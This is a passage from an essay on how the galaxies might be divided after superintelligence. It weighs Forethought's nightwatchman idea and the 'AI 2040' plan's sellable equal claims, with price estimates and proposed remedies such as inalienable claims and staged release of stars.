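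Small holders would also have to worry about rule changes. Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to change the rules, for instance when everybody votes for a new prohibition or somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe. But a majority that can add a prohibition might also be able to weaken property protections, and the watchmen would then enforce the new rule everywhere. Unchangeable rules would protect small holders from later majorities, but would make any mistake in the original rules permanent.

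People with a small share would need influence while others were writing the rules. They could do without it afterwards only if the rules were permanent. If the rules could still be changed, they would need enough influence, or enough allies, to defend their guarantee at every vote.

Forethought adds that the watchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the settled galaxies for good. Most of the people who ever live might live after that point. If the watchmen did, anyone relying on them would keep their stars only as long as the neighbours within reach chose to leave them alone.

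## A test case: dividing the galaxies in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. The plan includes rules for dividing up the galaxies, and the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, other companies and countries catch up, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that the team gives a plan of this kind a 5–20% chance of happening.

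Most of the plan covers the years before 2040, by which time the people in it are rich. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The rules for space are in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, says the team took this material out of the main text because talk of galaxy auctions might put off policymakers in Washington.

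Critics and readers of the epilogue and the supplement describe these rules:

- Everyone receives claims to resources in space. One reader puts the expected portion at a ten-billionth of the accessible universe, or about two galaxies each.
- People can sell their claims for assets on Earth. The supplement suggests a waiting period first, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic.
- Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, apply in every settlement.
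- One scheme gives 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically.
- The release could come in stages: a tenth of the resources at the start, another tenth after a hundred years, a third after a thousand, and so on.

### How a sale turns wealth into control

If the claims were equal and everyone kept them, a person with no savings would own as much of the cosmos as a billionaire. But if people could sell their claims, the rich could buy them up, because they have far more land, housing and company shares to offer, and someone who cares little about distant galaxies has no reason to refuse a good price. The buyers would be trading part of one planet's wealth for a permanent share of nearly everything else, and their fortunes would only need to be worth something on the day of the sale. Once every galaxy had an owner, people who had sold their claims could not catch up by working or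 saving. Whoever was rich when superintelligence arrived could control most of the accessible universe for as long as property rights last.

The critic who made the lifespan argument says the epilogue acknowledges this and treats it as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful outcome. Those who sold would still be rich by the standards of 2026. The team also considers large-scale redistribution of wealth politically infeasible, so handing out something new and leaving existing fortunes alone may look like the best available option. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that powerful AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone.

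The AI Futures Project does worry about concentrated power, and predicted in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, that a race to superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Presumably it sees a difference between a ruler who seizes the future and owners who bought their galaxies from willing sellers and must respect everyone's rights. Someone who only wants a good life can accept that difference. A longtermist might accept it too, but would first ask what the buyers intended to do with the galaxies.

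### What a galaxy might cost

A rough estimate from early 2026 assumes that the 20 billion accessible galaxies are together worth as much as everything people own, about $500 trillion. Each galaxy would then cost $25,000, or $13,000 counting only the $260 trillion that people can readily invest. A buyer would need to invest that amount today, assuming the investment grows as fast as the world's wealth until the sale.

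The lower bound is about $250 per galaxy, at which all the galaxies together would cost 1% of the world's assets. If a small minority bought the universe for less than that, whoever held power a thousand years later might declare the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the owners' probes. A price under $250 would suggest that hardly anyone wanted galaxies or that buyers expected to lose them.

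The next table applies these prices to two groups. The ordinary group has 1% of the world's people and 0.01% of its wealth, and the wealthy group has 0.01% of the people and 10% of the wealth. The last two rows assume that a group keeps its own claims and spends everything else it has on buying more of them.

| Rule | Ordinary group | Wealthy group |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies in proportion to wealth | 2 million | 2 billion |
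| Equal claims, no sales | 200 million | 2 million |
| Equal claims, sales at $25,000 each | 202 million | 2 billion |
| Equal claims, sales at $250 each | 400 million | As many as others will sell |

Equal claims give the ordinary group a hundred times as many galaxies as a division by wealth would, and its members can keep them by refusing to sell. Free sale is dangerous to people who want influence because everyone else might sell. At $250 a galaxy, the wealthy group could buy out every willing seller with a tenth of its fortune. Competing bids would push the price up, but the buyers would still all be people with money.

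Whether the sellers do badly depends on what they value. The AI Futures Project expects world output to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. If investments kept pace, one person's equal share, two and a half galaxies, would bring $125,000 at the low price and $12.5 million at the high one. Someone with satiable values might gladly take either sum for something they would never visit, but accepting would be a serious mistake for someone with linear values.

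A price as low as $125,000 looks doubtful in the world of the plan, though, because it is about a month of the 2035 dividend, if the two figures are comparable. One reader doubts there would be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell, because even people who cared only mildly about their galaxies would want a lot for them. Timing probably matters most. Someone who has just lost a job and has no dividend yet might sell their galaxies for a few hundred dollars, but would keep them if the offer came ten years later. This is a good and not especially paternalistic reason for a waiting period.

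Buying galaxies may also be a poor use of a longtermist's money. A millionth of the galaxies, or 20,000, would cost between $5 million and $500 million at these prices. One reader of the estimate, who put the cost at around $20 million, thought altruists could find donations that did a hundred times as much good. The estimate includes the caveat that it fails if most people can't earn the average return, in which case very few would own even one galaxy.

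### Why a rich underclass might still be a problem

The critic would be grateful for the future in *AI 2040* and ranks it in the best 5% of outcomes we could expect, but objects that *AI 2040* presents a permanent underclass as acceptable. According to the lifespan argument, even a rich underclass would lose years of life. Politicians might also drop the condition that everyone is rich and say only that a permanent underclass is fine.

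The critic's best argument is that people who expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives have a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand, by taking reckless bets, cutting corners, and fighting any safety measure that would delay their gains. The supplement contains a similar warning, that people who expect a division based on bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for position instead of reducing risk.

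This should worry people who think a small share is enough, because a scramble that ends in catastrophe leaves them with nothing. If they trust the guarantee, they have no reason to join the scramble. But jokes about escaping the underclass are already common in Silicon Valley, which suggests that many people don't trust it.

The critic accepts that redistribution is politically unlikely and looks for remedies that don't need it. One reader thinks the critic gives up on redistribution too easily. This reader argues that people now defend inequality because it rewards work and talent, or because they hope to be rich one day, and that neither reason would apply in an economy that no longer needed human workers.

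### Claims that nobody can sell

The critic's first remedy is to make the claims inalienable, so that no one could sell them, pledge them for a loan or lease them for a thousand years. Some rights are already inalienable by law. People in the United States can't sell their organs, sign away their Social Security benefits or sell themselves into slavery.

The critic compares the epilogue's design to the privatisation of Russian industry after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The comparison fits the outcome better than it fits people's reasons for selling. Many of those Russians were poor, whereas the sellers in *AI 2040* would have a large income and excellent AI advice. A well-informed person might still sell because they had no use for a galaxy. They would lose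 nothing they cared about, but the sale would still concentrate control.

A ban on sales would do little harm to people who want only enough, since they would lose only the chance to turn a claim into cash. For longtermists the result is mixed. A ban stops a few people from buying up the galaxies, but it also blocks the bargain in which a satisfied majority takes the Milky Way and a minority with linear values takes the rest. The ordinary group in the table would have 1% of the galaxies forever, even if the other owners cared little about theirs. So a ban helps the group only if the likely buyers would use the galaxies worse than indifferent owners would. The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for a galaxy, even if only to mine it and send the proceeds home, but that use could be almost worthless to someone who wanted the galaxy full of flourishing lives.

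A narrower ban might avoid most of this loss. The critic mainly objects to people trading claims for assets on Earth, because this lets people use existing wealth to buy galaxies. A rule could forbid such sales and still let people swap one claim in space for another. That would be enough for the Milky Way bargain, in which both sides trade galaxies. The rule would need enforcement, because buyers would look for ways to pay sellers secretly.

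### Rights everywhere, and a reward for altruists

Universal rights are the part of the epilogue that the critic firmly supports, and they are necessary on both views. They protect people who hold little, and they limit what happens in galaxies that a small group will never control. In the earlier case, a group has 0.01% of the galaxies, and each of the others' galaxies is a tenth as bad as each of the group's is good, so the future scores −10% by the group's standards. If the rights prevented that misery and nothing better replaced it, the score would rise to 0.01%, which avoids a disaster but still leaves the group with almost none of what it hoped for.

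Someone also has to define the rights. The supplement acknowledges that advanced AI may need to think at length about their exact limits, such as which experiences count as bad. One reader fears that bans on slavery and torture would not stop believers from having loyal AI systems keep them faithful to a creed forever. Another answers that few creeds would survive unchanged for long, and that tolerance has worked better than fighting over religion.

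The scheme for altruists is the only rule on the list that allocates galaxies according to what their owners are likely to do with them. It would set aside two billion galaxies. If people with altruistic values would otherwise have held 0.01% of the galaxies, this would multiply their share about a thousandfold, while someone who wants only enough to be well off would hardly notice. The critic finds the scheme unconvincing because people who fear permanent inequality will accumulate wealth instead of behaving well in hope of a prize, and because people will try to game any measure of altruism. Judges who used superintelligent AI to review people's past behavior would be harder to fool than a points system, but they would need to agree on what altruism is, and the groups competing for the galaxies would disagree about that.

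### Leaving most of space for later

The critic's second remedy is to divide only the region within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to some future contest or civic process. The nearest region contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people alive today. If the star were like the Sun, each person's share would supply more than 20 billion times the power that all of humanity now uses. People who only want enough would get nearly everything they want from this first release, and they could be indifferent to the rest.

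Releasing galaxies in stages also weakens the incentive to scramble for wealth. If galaxies were divided in proportion to wealth, an extra 1% of the world's wealth would bring 1% of them in a single division, but only 0.1% in a first round that released a tenth of them. Later rounds could follow different rules, and people could correct mistakes between rounds. But early winners might use their gains to do better in the next round, and the critic admits that the process would need some adjustment to stay fair.

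Copying is a harder problem. A reader points out that people could win later rounds by cloning themselves, or by having many children and shaping them to share their parents' aims. Someone who doubled their copies every year would outnumber today's population after 33 years. The critic would count all of a person's copies as one claimant, and would treat forcing values on other offspring as a possible breach of universal rights. Counting copies this way requires a line between a copy and a new person, but copies would start to differ as soon as they had separate experiences. Limiting claims to people alive on a certain date would be simpler, but it would leave out everyone born later.

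The speed of the probes sets another limit. If settlers launched probes at 99% of the speed of light, a message sent ten years later would not catch up with them until they were about 1,000 light-years away. People on Earth would have about ten years from launch to decide what should happen in the second shell, and about ten more for each shell after that. Rounds a century apart would come too late unless the probes stopped at each boundary and waited for instructions.

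### Waiting before anyone launches

It would be simpler not to send the probes yet. MacAskill treats governing space as one of several ways to keep humanity's options open, along with making commitments that expire and slowing the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Forethought warns that whoever first grabbed the solar system's unclaimed resources could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority, because those resources might bring a billionfold increase in energy. In its nightwatchman proposal, Forethought suggests holding the probes back until people have thought carefully about the watchmen's rules and technology is advanced enough for them to see which dangers the watchmen must prevent.

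*Carving up the future* offers a precedent for moving too fast. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had signed a treaty that drew a line dividing the newly found lands between them. They had no maps of the lands, and Europeans did not yet agree that Columbus had found a new continent. The people who lived there had no part in the treaty, and Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of it.

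In a short story about settling space, humanity takes the opposite course and debates the question while everyone still lives on one planet. The characters leave alone every galaxy with at least a 1% chance of developing advanced life, about a third of the total, and divide the rest equally among twelve billion people, which gives each person about one galaxy.

At Ord's rate of about three a year, waiting from 2040 to 2100 would put about 200 galaxies out of reach, which is only one in every hundred million reachable galaxies. People who want only enough to live well would lose nothing as long as they could use the solar system in the meantime.

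The danger is that somebody breaks the agreement. A country that quietly launched first could end up with far more than any auction would have given it. Astral Codex Ten says the biggest risk of slowing AI too much is that the deal breaks down, and notes that American and Russian nuclear treaties lasted a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. In *AI 2040*, trustworthy AI systems take final control of the most dangerous weapons around 2040, and similar systems might enforce a ban on launches. Without them, a long delay would favour whoever was most willing to cheat.

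### A division both sides could accept

The two sides could probably agree to release nearby stars first, in equal portions that nobody can sell, with universal rights everywhere, and to leave the rest of the stars undecided for now. People who only want enough would get it immediately. Longtermists would give up very little, because ten million stars are at most one part in a hundred trillion of the 10<sup>21</sup> or more that Ord thinks are within reach.

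They would still have to settle who decides about the remainder, and after a delay the outcome would depend on politics rather than wealth. The ordinary group has 1% of the world's people but only 0.01% of its wealth, so it does far better under any rule that counts people. But its position could weaken during the delay if governments stopped needing its members' work or if digital minds gained the vote. The group would therefore want everyone to agree now on who will have a say, for example through equal claims that take effect later, while leaving open how the galaxies will be used.
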